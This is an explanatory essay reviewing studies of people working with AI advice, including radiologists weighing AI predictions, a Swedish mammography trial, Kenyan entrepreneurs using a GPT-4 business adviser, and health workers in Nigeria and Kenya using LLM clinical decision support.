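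If people combine evidence badly, an organisation can delegate cases instead of relying on them to combine it. This means deciding in advance which cases go to the AI alone, which to a person alone, and which to a person with AI advice. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out the best division for airspace opacity, assigning each case according to the AI's prediction. They assumed a cost of $10 for each case a radiologist reads and no cost for the AI.

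The best division of cases between radiologists and AI depends on how much a missed finding costs. Below about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than the mistakes it prevents. As the cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain, but seeing the prediction made them do worse in those cases. When the prediction was confidently low, seeing it helped them, but the AI alone did better still. A radiologist with AI advice was therefore the best choice in few cases.

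The most accurate division of cases between radiologists and the AI would reduce the harm from mistakes and save about $4.90 of radiologist time per case, compared with having an unaided radiologist read everything. The best policy would be quite different for a radiologist who combined evidence correctly. They would see the AI's prediction for every case they handled, because it could only help. If a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would always reach the same decision in those cases.

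These results were calculated from an experiment, not observed in a hospital that adopted the policy. The calculations treat one finding at a time, although a real X-ray may show several, and having a radiologist who is already reading the image check for another finding costs little more. Radiologists might also behave differently once they knew how the sorting worked, because if they were sent only doubtful cases, they could infer something about the AI's prediction from receiving a case.

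### A screening trial in which AI sorts the work

The closest large test in practice is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up about a tenth of the total.

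*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports that a radiologist read every examination and could see the software's score, so the software never decided a case alone. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the images without them. They were instructed to call back women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

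*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to an AI group or a standard-reading group. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the standard-reading group (5.0 per 1,000). The AI group required 44% fewer readings and had no significant rise in false alarms.

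Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer were missed, since some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the results met that criterion.

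In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto describes the difference as a 12% reduction, which is more than the trial established, since the plausible range runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The evidence is firmer for sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. The trial has not measured deaths from breast cancer.

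MASAI shows that an AI can safely decide how much expert attention a case receives, at least in this programme. The radiologists saw the AI's output on every case, so the trial does not test the stricter division that Agarwal and colleagues propose. If anything, it shows that experts can work well with visible advice when the procedure limits how much they have to weigh it. The radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's marks and had a standing rule for handling the highest scores.

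The published results cannot show how much of the gain came from the sorting, the marks or the rule. Lång told Allegretto that the team is now running the same software on the control group's examinations, which would let them compare how radiologists read similar cases with and without it. The trial reserved single reading for radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging, so it provides little evidence about whether someone with less training could have done the job.

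### Training people or dividing the work

Autor draws a different lesson from the radiology experiment than Agarwal and colleagues, who ran it. In his 2024 essay, he argues that the doctors had not learned when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, and that professionals therefore need training in using such tools. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, not to a radiologist with AI advice. The positions are compatible in principle, because Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the cases only as long as radiologists keep making these mistakes. They calculate that if training corrected the mistakes, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI advice.

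The disagreement is largely about whether training can correct the mistakes, and the experiment does not settle that. Before it began, the radiologists read about the AI's performance, looked at 50 example cases with its predictions and had to pass a comprehension test. This was enough to explain the tool, but they did not get extended practice with feedback on their own decisions, which a serious training programme would presumably include.

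The formula shows that teaching people to trust the AI more could make their answers worse. Suppose training raised both b and d to 1 but left radiologists unaware of overlap. Their answer would rise from 34% to the correct 67% in the example where the AI's evidence is new. It would also rise to 67% in the example where most of the evidence overlaps, although the correct answer there is 23%. Training would have to teach people to ask what the AI could have noticed that they had not, which is hard to judge from a percentage alone.

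Practice changes how much weight people give an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Individual radiologists still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the flags and others almost none.

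A falling rejection rate could mean that the radiologists had learned the AI's strengths or that they had stopped looking as carefully. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both the radiologists and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots before the follow-up scans. Patient mortality did not change, while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

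A third option is to let software do the weighing. The radiologist would enter a probability, and a formula fitted to past cases would combine it with the AI's. In the experiment, a simple formula like this ranked above 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. The radiologists' judgments therefore contained information the AI lacked, even though the radiologists could not combine their judgments with the AI's themselves. Agarwal and colleagues leave this option for later research, partly because people who know that a formula will discount their opinion may start to exaggerate it.

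### What changes when the person is not an expert

These radiologists were all trained professionals, so non-experts may make different mistakes. Underweighting advice may be partly a habit of experts. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals who made forecasts for work gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

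A non-expert's b may therefore be closer to 1, which helps when the AI knows much more than they do but also makes them readier to follow it when it is wrong, as the inexperienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment. Those radiologists had little evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's, so even the correct weights in the formula would have left them close to the AI's answer.

Overlap between the AI's evidence and one's own should also be less of a problem for someone who can't read the X-ray at all, because everything the AI reports from the image is new to them. They may know when the cough started or which medicines the patient takes, and an AI given only the image doesn't have that information. Treating the two sources of evidence as independent is then close to correct. But clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy because they could interpret it, and a non-expert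 may not know what the cough implies.

A chatbot's advice can also overlap with a person's other sources, because the chatbot may have learned from the same websites or from others that copied them. A parent who reads three websites about a rash and then asks a chatbot may therefore mistake its answer for independent confirmation of the diagnosis. The overlap is greater still if the parent mentions the suspected diagnosis in the question. The experiments with simulated patients showed that a user's own theory can bias the answer towards it, so the chatbot's agreement then gives the parent very little new evidence.

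Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of their radiologist data by Yu and co-authors (2024), who found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would gain from it. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a clearer pattern after also accounting for how well the radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy about equally well, the less accurate gained more.

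In the earlier experiments, experienced people resisted wrong advice better, but less skilled people can also gain more from right advice, so this result does not contradict those experiments. The pattern cannot be extended to people with no training, because even the least accurate participants were working radiologists.

The case for delegation also changes when the user is not an expert. Agarwal and colleagues would send uncertain cases to an unaided radiologist because radiologists did better than the AI on those cases. A nurse or a patient usually would not do better, so those cases would have to go to an expert. This could still spread expertise, because the non-expert could handle the other cases by following the AI's recommendations. But the AI's stated uncertainty would have to be reliable, and someone would have to test it on past cases and decide how uncertain the AI must be before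 a case goes to an expert. A hospital can organise that, but a person asking a chatbot at home usually gets advice with no probability attached and has to decide alone whether the case needs an expert.

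## Choosing among plausible suggestions: entrepreneurs given AI business advice

A shop owner who asks a chatbot how to earn more gets a list of ideas, such as a loyalty scheme, bulk discounts and home delivery. All of these have worked for some shops, so the owner can't choose among them by spotting a false statement or looking something up. The owner has to judge which idea suits the shop's customers, competitors and available cash. A patient deciding whether to trust an AI's diagnosis, by contrast, can at least assume that the question has a right answer.

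The owner also cannot accept all the advice, as someone can with a yes/no answer, because a shop with money for one new venture cannot follow five suggestions. Suppose the five would change its profits by −10%, −5%, 0%, +5% and +10%. An owner who picks at random gains nothing on average, one who recognizes the best idea gains 10%, and one who is drawn to the worst loses 10%, although all three received the same suggestions. The choice hardly matters when the options are about equally good, as with five polite versions of an email.

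### A field experiment in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (*Management Science*, 2026), Otis, Clarke and colleagues measured how AI advice affects real businesses. In May 2023, working with the Busara Center, a Kenyan research organisation, they began recruiting business owners through Facebook advertisements. The advertisements did not mention AI, so they did not particularly attract people keen on it. The researchers then ran three surveys and dropped anyone who did not own a business, failed an attention check or missed a survey.

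That left 640 owners, whose businesses included farms, clothes shops and food stalls. Their average age was 26, just over half had completed college, and their average monthly profit was about 19,550 Kenyan shillings (roughly $120). The researchers randomly gave 322 access to an AI assistant and the other 318 links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization. They expected the guides to have almost no effect. Mehmood (2024) had found that even training sent by text message drew little engagement from micro-entrepreneurs and had no effect in the longer run.

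The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4, which owners could message on WhatsApp. The researchers instructed it to find out about the business and then offer three to five practical, inexpensive strategies, each with a number the owner could type to learn more. They told owners to describe their situation in detail, warned them that the advice might be incorrect or unhelpful, and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to use.

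Four more surveys followed in September and October 2023. In each, owners reported their revenue and profits for the past week and the past month, and the researchers combined the four figures into a performance index. Of the 640 owners, 634 answered at least one of these surveys and 97% completed all four.

On average, access to the assistant made no detectable difference. The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose earlier performance was below the median (low performers) with the rest (high performers). Low performers with the assistant did nearly 10% worse than low performers with the guides. High performers may have done over 15% better with the assistant. The gap between the two effects was more than 0.20 standard deviations.

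"Worse" here means worse than similar owners who received the guides, not necessarily that anyone's profits fell. Average monthly profit rose in both groups, from about 20,100 to 25,700 shillings with the guides and from 19,000 to 26,000 with the assistant. But profits also became more unequal among businesses with the assistant, where the standard deviation rose from 23,800 to 34,100 shillings, compared with a rise from 23,000 to 27,900 among those with the guides. One would expect this if AI helped the stronger businesses and held back the weaker ones, although a few very successful firms could also have caused it.

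### Similar questions, different changes

The gap could have arisen because low performers asked worse questions, received worse answers or made worse use of similar answers. Otis and colleagues had the full text of 4,810 messages to the assistant, its replies, and the owners' descriptions of how they had changed their businesses.

| | Low performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| Median messages sent to the assistant | 9 | 8 |
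| Median suggestions received | 15 | 15 |
| Owners given the guides who mentioned discounts or advertising | 41% | 55% |
| Difference among owners given the assistant | +12 points | −5 points (not significant) |
| Increase in owners who mentioned the AI, compared with the guides group | 2 points (not significant) | 10 points |

High and low performers asked about similar topics and received replies of similar length. In a 2024 working paper, researchers trained a program to guess from an owner's messages which group the owner belonged to. It was right 49% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the larger group. It did no better when guessing from the assistant's replies.

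Owners in both groups also seem to have acted on the advice. A word in the assistant's replies to an owner was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in that owner's description of business changes, even after the researchers accounted for the words in the owner's questions. Low performers with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising more often than those with the guides. High performers with the assistant used more unusual words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests changes specific to their trade.

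Otis and colleagues conclude that the gap came from which advice owners chose to follow. In their article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), they write that cutting prices and buying advertising often reduced margins and raised costs without bringing in enough new business.

The figures in the table complicate this explanation. About 53% of low performers with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 55% of high performers without it, so such changes are not in themselves a sign of bad judgement. They could still have been wrong for the particular businesses that made them, but keyword counts can't show that. Most high performers with the assistant didn't mention it when describing their changes, so the description of skilled owners working closely with the AI is based on a minority of them.

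### Three owners and what they did with the advice

The study's appendix includes two complete conversations. In one, a low performer who sold milk had lost customers after a supplier's price rise forced the shop to raise its own prices. The assistant suggested explaining the increase, adding small gifts, stressing quality, engaging with customers or offering flexible prices. The owner asked for more detail on flexible prices, and the assistant proposed smaller quantities, bulk discounts and promotions.

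Later the milk seller asked what else to sell. The assistant listed tea and coffee, cereals, bread, sweeteners and other dairy products, and the seller chose dairy. The assistant advised starting with a small quantity and warned that dairy needs proper storage. The seller came back with no reliable supplier and did not know why customers disliked the new products. In a later message, the seller said they had tried yoghurt, which "didn't work". The assistant did not ask why, and its next list of ideas began with making cheese.

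Selling yoghurt was a reasonable idea for a milk shop, and nobody could have rejected it by checking a fact. To predict the result, the owner would have needed to know about local suppliers and tastes. The assistant did not know about these either, although its instructions were to learn about the business before giving advice.

The other conversation is with a high performer who ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus, among many competitors. The assistant suggested a distinctive menu, better service, a loyalty scheme, community events and cleanliness. The owner objected that new dishes would raise prices for low- or middle-income customers, and that community events would cost money. The assistant then suggested affordable local ingredients, smaller portions and paper punch cards.

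The owner then tried a special meal, reported "quite fair" returns and asked whether to replace the whole menu. The assistant recommended adding one dish at a time and asking customers for their opinions. The owner pointed out that many customers were passengers passing through, whose opinions might not be reliable. The assistant then suggested asking regulars and watching which dishes came back with leftovers.

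The stall owner applied contextual information, and each objection made the next reply more useful. An analysis of topics and message lengths would miss this difference between the two conversations. So some owners may have been better at questioning the assistant, even though the questions were similar overall. But two conversations are not enough to show whether high performers did this more often.

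A third owner, also a high performer, raised chickens. The appendix gives only this owner's description of the changes, not the conversation. The owner had bought new chicks that the assistant recommended and could now sell a chick for 250 to 300 shillings instead of 150. The business had also started selling broilers and feed. The owner had also cut some prices slightly to compete, a generic change of the kind that supposedly hurt the low performers.

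### Whether judgement explains the gap

An owner with no judgement would pick suggestions roughly at random and get their average effect, so poor judgement alone does not explain why low performers did worse than owners with the guides. Either the assistant's typical suggestion was worse for their businesses than what they would otherwise have done, or they tended to choose the harmful ones. The second explanation is plausible because any owner can cut prices immediately, while a new product needs a supplier and money. In that case, the low performers may have recognised the better ideas but been unable to afford them.

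The researchers divided owners by past revenue and profit, which depend on capital, location and luck as well as judgement, and did not measure judgement directly. Because they assigned the assistant at random, it is reasonable to attribute the difference between low performers with and without it to the assistant. But they did not randomly assign past performance, so the experiment cannot show which feature of the low performers or their businesses made the advice harmful. High performers might have chosen the same kinds of suggestions and carried them out better.

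Past performance is also a poor measure of the kind of expertise the verification objection is about. Running a food stall does not normally require formal training, and all the participants were already in business, so the experiment compares weaker owners with stronger ones rather than untrained people with experts.

The explanation for the gap is more tentative than the finding that it exists. The researchers had planned survey questions about seven possible mechanisms, including management practices and innovation, but the answers showed no consistent pattern, so they turned to the entrepreneurs' messages. The February 2024 version of the paper concluded that low performers did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks. Later versions report no meaningful difference between the questions that high and low performers asked. The explanation changed after more analysis, which shows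 that the same messages could support more than one.

The estimated gap between high and low performers also shrank between versions, from 0.27 standard deviations in the working paper to nearly 0.25 in a later preprint and just over 0.20 in the published article. After a correction for testing several effects at once, the gap and the loss among low performers remained statistically significant. The gain among high performers did not reach the usual 5% threshold.

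The researchers had also planned to analyse the results on a log-like scale, which emphasises percentage changes. They preferred plain shillings because the log-like scale is very sensitive to businesses that report zero revenue. The working paper describes the results on that scale as its weakest. The researchers' reason is sound, but the finding would be more secure if it held equally well on both scales.

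The assistant used a 2023 model and had no access to owners' accounts. With a current model, owners might get more questions, or a warning that a discount would wipe out the profit on an item, but they would still have to supply the details of their costs and customers. The effect did not differ detectably between weekly ChatGPT users and others, so experience with chatbots does not seem to have mattered much. It is unclear how much experience the owners had. According to the appendix, 36% used ChatGPT at least weekly, but according to the researchers' article for managers, 80% had never used any such tool.

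### Later trials

Several later studies have tested AI help for businesses, but under different conditions. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) compared two randomly assigned groups of students. The 36 who practised with AI scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for the 16 who did not. The difference was statistically significant but uncertain because there were so few students, and a better plan does not necessarily lead to a more profitable firm.

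Researchers at Harvard and the business school INSEAD tested training in how to use AI. According to a blog post by McAulay, startups that learned where AI could help their business were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers and generated 1.9 times as much revenue as startups that were taught general entrepreneurship. The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. This resembles the upper half of the Kenyan result, but the percentiles describe revenues after the training, so they do not show that the firms that started out strongest gained most, or that any weak firm lost.

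In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), an online retailer built AI into seven parts of its business, for example by adding AI-written descriptions to product pages. It tested the changes in randomized experiments with between 30,000 and 13 million subjects. Sellers did not have to choose among suggestions, and the estimated gains were often larger for smaller sellers. This fits the idea that weaker businesses do worse when they have to choose, although a large online platform differs from a Kenyan market stall in many other ways.

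None of these studies gave an open-ended adviser to both weaker and stronger owners and compared the results, so they neither replicate nor contradict the losses among low performers in Kenya. David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan experiment, told Columbia Business School there is "some evidence" that adding human coaches can help, but the school's article does not name a study.

Trials in other countries may test more closely whether the Kenyan pattern holds elsewhere, but only if the researchers report results separately for weaker and stronger businesses. In Uganda, Anderson and colleagues registered an experiment, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (2026), in which half the participating entrepreneurs in Kampala receive a language model as a substitute mentor. Its advice focuses on customers and demand, a narrower range than in Kenya. In Tanzania, the research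 organisation IPA is helping to evaluate voice-based training and an AI voice chatbot with 1,200 business owners. That trial, registered as *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026), is due to end on December 31, 2026. A Chilean trial, *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025), combines an introduction to AI with lessons in marketing and inventory management.

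### Why owners learn slowly from results

An owner who chose a bad suggestion might be expected to notice and drop it. But a change that hurts profits can look like a success. Suppose a shop buys phone chargers for 700 shillings and sells them for 1,000. A 10% discount reduces the profit on each charger from 300 shillings to 200, so the shop has to sell 50% more of them just to earn what it did before. In general, if the profit margin is m and the discount is d, both as shares of the original price, the required rise in sales is

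d ÷ (m − d)

If sales rise by 30%, the shop is visibly busier, but its profit on chargers is 13% lower. One low performer with the AI assistant reported that posting online "has brought more customers", and was also offering a discount on larger purchases. Another wrote that free delivery "is really working out for me". Both may have been right, but the number of customers or orders isn't enough to tell whether a change is profitable. Educate!, an organisation that trains young people in Kenya, says many early-stage businesses fail partly because they lack insight into their profitability.

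Even an owner with perfect accounts would struggle to isolate the effect of one decision. Average profits among the owners with the guides rose by 28% over the study without help from the AI. If a bad suggestion left an owner's profits 10% lower than they would otherwise have been, a 28% rise would become a 15% rise, and the owner might well credit the suggestion. An owner has only one business to judge by, and even with hundreds to compare, the researchers could not tell in their 2024 working paper whether the assistant's average effect was slightly negative, zero or moderately positive.

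Some changes also cost money before they pay off. A loyalty scheme gives away meals before it brings in extra customers, and an advertisement may attract a buyer months after the owner paid for it. The experiment followed owners for only about two months after they got the assistant, so some investments may have looked like losses because they had not yet paid off. If low performers spent more on advertising, their results might have looked better a year later, or worse if the advertising never worked.

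Owners also tend to change several things at once. One high performer added phone repairs, speakers, electric wires, gas cylinders and free delivery on large orders, and believed the gas had "added a fortune". That is hard to confirm without separate accounts for each product. The milk seller got a clearer result, since the yoghurt plainly failed, but still didn't know whether the supplier, the price or the taste was to blame. Each would call for a different next step.

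## Doing work beyond one's training with AI help

The Kenyan entrepreneurs used AI in businesses they were already running. A few experiments have tested more directly whether AI lets people work beyond their training, by giving workers an AI and a task that a better-trained colleague would normally do.

### Health workers writing care plans in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, ran such a test with 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers hold three-year diplomas focused on prevention, basic treatment, maternal health and referral. The clinics' physicians have at least a four-year medical degree and an internship. In understaffed public clinics, community workers often treat whoever comes in, even if the case is beyond their training. Many of the study's 660 patients were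 such cases, and the workers would normally have sent 77% of them to a physician.

Each patient first saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests, prescriptions and advice. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker wrote a second version. The researchers had warned workers that the comments might be wrong and told them to adopt only what they agreed with. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so nobody's care depended on the AI. Afterwards the physician graded the worker's two plans, labeled only A and B.

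The workers made many changes. They altered prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%, and in 95% of encounters they reported that the AI had helped them provide better care. The physicians were much less impressed. They considered 64% of the original plans not fully appropriate, so there was plenty to improve, but the figure for the revised plans was only about one percentage point lower. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the data make an improvement of more than about four points unlikely. (These ratings cover 450 patients, mainly because a software error in the first weeks always showed physicians the original plan first.)

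A few measures improved slightly. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share that lacked care instructions fell 2.2 points from 41%. But the number of tests physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, which gave them an objective standard. The tests found anaemia in 49 patients, but the workers' original plans included an anaemia test for only four of them. After the AI's comments, workers added 27 anaemia tests, which found one more case. They also dropped about 30 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive. In that case the AI had advised confirming a positive test before treating, but the worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. The advice was sound, and the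 worker made the mistake in carrying it out.

The physicians also ordered a test for only four of the 49 patients with anaemia, so their judgement is an imperfect standard. But they ordered far fewer unnecessary tests than the workers, particularly for malaria.

### Which recommendations the workers followed

To find out why so many changes did so little good, Abaluck and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, judge whether following each of the AI's recommendations would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's. The AI had made about 3.8 recommendations per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. The workers followed 34% of all recommendations.

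The paper's counts also show how well workers picked out the helpful recommendations of each kind.

| Subject of the recommendation | Followed, if it brought the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

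The workers rejected 66% of the bad recommendations and 63% of the good ones, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. They had some ability to judge prescriptions and advice, but almost none to judge which tests made sense. One possible reason is that a test's value depends on how likely the patient is to have the disease, which is harder to learn to estimate than the standard treatment for a known disease is to learn.

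Even if the workers had judged the AI's advice perfectly, most of the differences between their prescriptions and the physician's would have remained. On average, a worker's original plan contained 1.7 prescriptions that the physician's lacked and omitted 1.1 that the physician's contained. The AI made only about 0.5 prescription recommendations per patient that would have reduced these differences. If each corrected one item, following all of them and no bad ones would have removed less than a fifth of the differences. The workers were poor at telling good advice from bad, but this explains only part of the disappointing result, because the AI also made too few useful recommendations to bring their plans in line with a physician's.

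Some of that weakness came from the workers' notes. When the researchers gave the AI the physician's record of the symptoms and examination instead of the worker's, its recommendations about tests improved. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan. As in the Oxford trial, the way the person described the case limited what the AI could contribute, though this was not the only limit.

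All these figures treat the physician's plan as the right one. Each patient saw only one physician, so the study cannot show how often two physicians would have disagreed with each other. Some recommendations counted as unhelpful may have been reasonable alternatives.

### Why reviewers who read the notes were more impressed

Three academic physicians in Kano, who had not met the patients, reviewed the plans for 59 of them. Two of the three reviewed each plan, along with the on-site physician's notes and the test results. They found an error in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones. For the same 59 patients, the on-site physicians had found fault with 93% of the original plans and about 89% of the revised ones.

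Much of the difference seems to concern high blood pressure. The AI often prompted workers to address it, and the academic reviewers gave more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. In the paper's example of the AI's comments, the worker's note recorded a reading of 163/107 in a patient with a painful joint. The AI put rechecking and treating the blood pressure at the top of its list, although the researchers' instructions called high blood pressure a low priority in most cases.

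Reviews based on written records can make AI help look better than it is, because the AI and the reviewer both rely on the worker's notes. If a plan ignores a high reading in the notes, the AI can correct the plan and the reviewer can see the improvement. But if the worker never asked about a symptom, the AI cannot recover it, and the reviewer may not learn that it mattered.

The academic reviewers may still have been right about blood pressure. They had four years of postgraduate training, and untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke years later. But the on-site physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The study cannot show which view was better. The 59 patients are also not typical, because the researchers chose cases in which the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen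 a large difference between the two plans.

### Clinical officers in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study, with a more favourable result based on reviews of notes. It took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi staffed mostly by clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a supervised one-year internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. They already do much of what a general practitioner does elsewhere, so the study tests whether AI can help them do their existing work better, not whether it can equip them to take on new work.

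Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while the officer fills in the patient's record. A green mark means the AI has found no problem, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red one opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on. One officer, Vyonne Njeri, described a typical success in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. A yellow box pointed out his fast heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri heard a murmur through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The AI had advised a check that Njeri knew how to do, so Njeri did not have to decide whether it was right about a diagnosis.

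Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers, and the study covered 39,849 visits. In a sample of notes, physicians who did not know about the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about one avoided in every 14 visits. Two physicians who rated the same note often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but this would mostly make a real difference harder to detect rather than produce a false one. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the raters and helped analyse the results.

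The tool helped much less in the first month, when treatment errors were only 4% lower with it, a difference that could have been chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached officers and showed each officer how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. Among officers without the tool, it would have stayed at about 40%. So most of the benefit appeared only once officers acted on the advice. But officers whose managers count red warnings also have a reason to write notes that avoid them, and the reviewers saw only the notes.

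The follow-up trial measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda officers to work with or without an almost identical tool between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and called them after 3 and 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis, emergency care and death.

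NPR reports a 23% decrease in failures, which differs from these counts because it is statistically adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. The adjustment matters because some clinics contributed many more patients to one group than to the other. The plausible range is from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, and it cannot rule out a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

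| | Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | Korom and colleagues, Kenya | Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 21 community health workers | 106 clinical officers | 103 clinical officers |
| Comparison | The same worker's plan before and after AI comments | Officers with and without the tool | Officers with and without the tool |
| When the AI gave advice | After the worker had finished a plan | During the visit | During the visit |
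| Who treated the patient | A physician | The clinical officer | The clinical officer |
| Main measure | Ratings by physicians who had examined the patient, and laboratory tests | Ratings of notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | Little or no improvement | Fewer errors | No significant difference |

The trial found the same pattern as the Nigerian study. Reviewers of 2,000 notes gave clearly higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. But the researchers found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, malaria prescriptions without a positive test, or new diagnoses of high blood pressure. The Nigerian study is stronger evidence against a large improvement in the quality of plans, because it compared two plans for the same patient. But it shows less about what AI might do in practice, because its workers had already committed to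 a plan when the advice arrived, saw only 25 to 40 patients each, and knew that a physician would take over.

The Kenyan officers' main fault was relying too little on the AI's advice. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 20% of this advice completely, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the panel considered their decision justified in only 28% of cases. Possible reasons include lack of knowledge and practical obstacles. Korom and colleagues describe officers who filled in the record after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, when changing the plan was awkward.

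The high rating for the warnings also does not prove that the Kenyan AI was far better than the Nigerian one. That rating covers only serious problems, and the judges again worked from records. The Nigerian figure covers every recommendation, each compared with the plan of a physician who had seen the patient.

The officers were not consistently sceptical either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers had to request advice from an earlier version of the tool. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and officers adopted it fully or partly in 67 of them (58%). By comparison, they changed their notes in response to the AI in 38% of all visits. They may have followed harmful advice more often because it was more concrete, as nearly half of it concerned medicines.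 The AI's advice also reduced a risk in the officer's original note in 118 visits, and a follow-up found no patient whom the harmful advice had hurt.

### Outlining and writing an article at a British firm

Community health workers and physicians share a field. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested how far AI can help people do the work of other occupations. The study involved 78 employees of IG, a British online trading firm. Some belonged to the occupation that normally writes the firm's articles, some to a closely related occupation and some to a more distant one. The researchers randomly assigned them to outline and then write an article with or without a custom-built AI tool.

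With the AI tool, both groups of outsiders produced outlines as good as the specialists'. In the writing task, only the outsiders from the neighbouring occupation matched them. The researchers call the point at which AI stops closing the gap a "GenAI wall". They say it depends on both the task and the distance between occupations, and neither alone would have predicted the result.

The sample is too small to show that any gap closed completely. Three occupations, each with and without AI, make six groups, so an even split would put 13 people in each. A comparison of two groups that size will usually miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation, the gap between an average writer and one at the 84th percentile. "Caught up" may therefore mean only that the remaining gap was too small to detect. The distant group's shortfall in writing was large enough to detect, although differences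 detected in small samples tend to be overestimates.

The contrast between the tasks is still plausible. An outline is short, and several may be equally good, so an outsider can use the AI's suggestion largely unchanged. A finished article contains hundreds of small choices about what to explain, what to leave out and which claims to qualify. Someone who does not know the subject or the readers has little basis for changing a weak paragraph.

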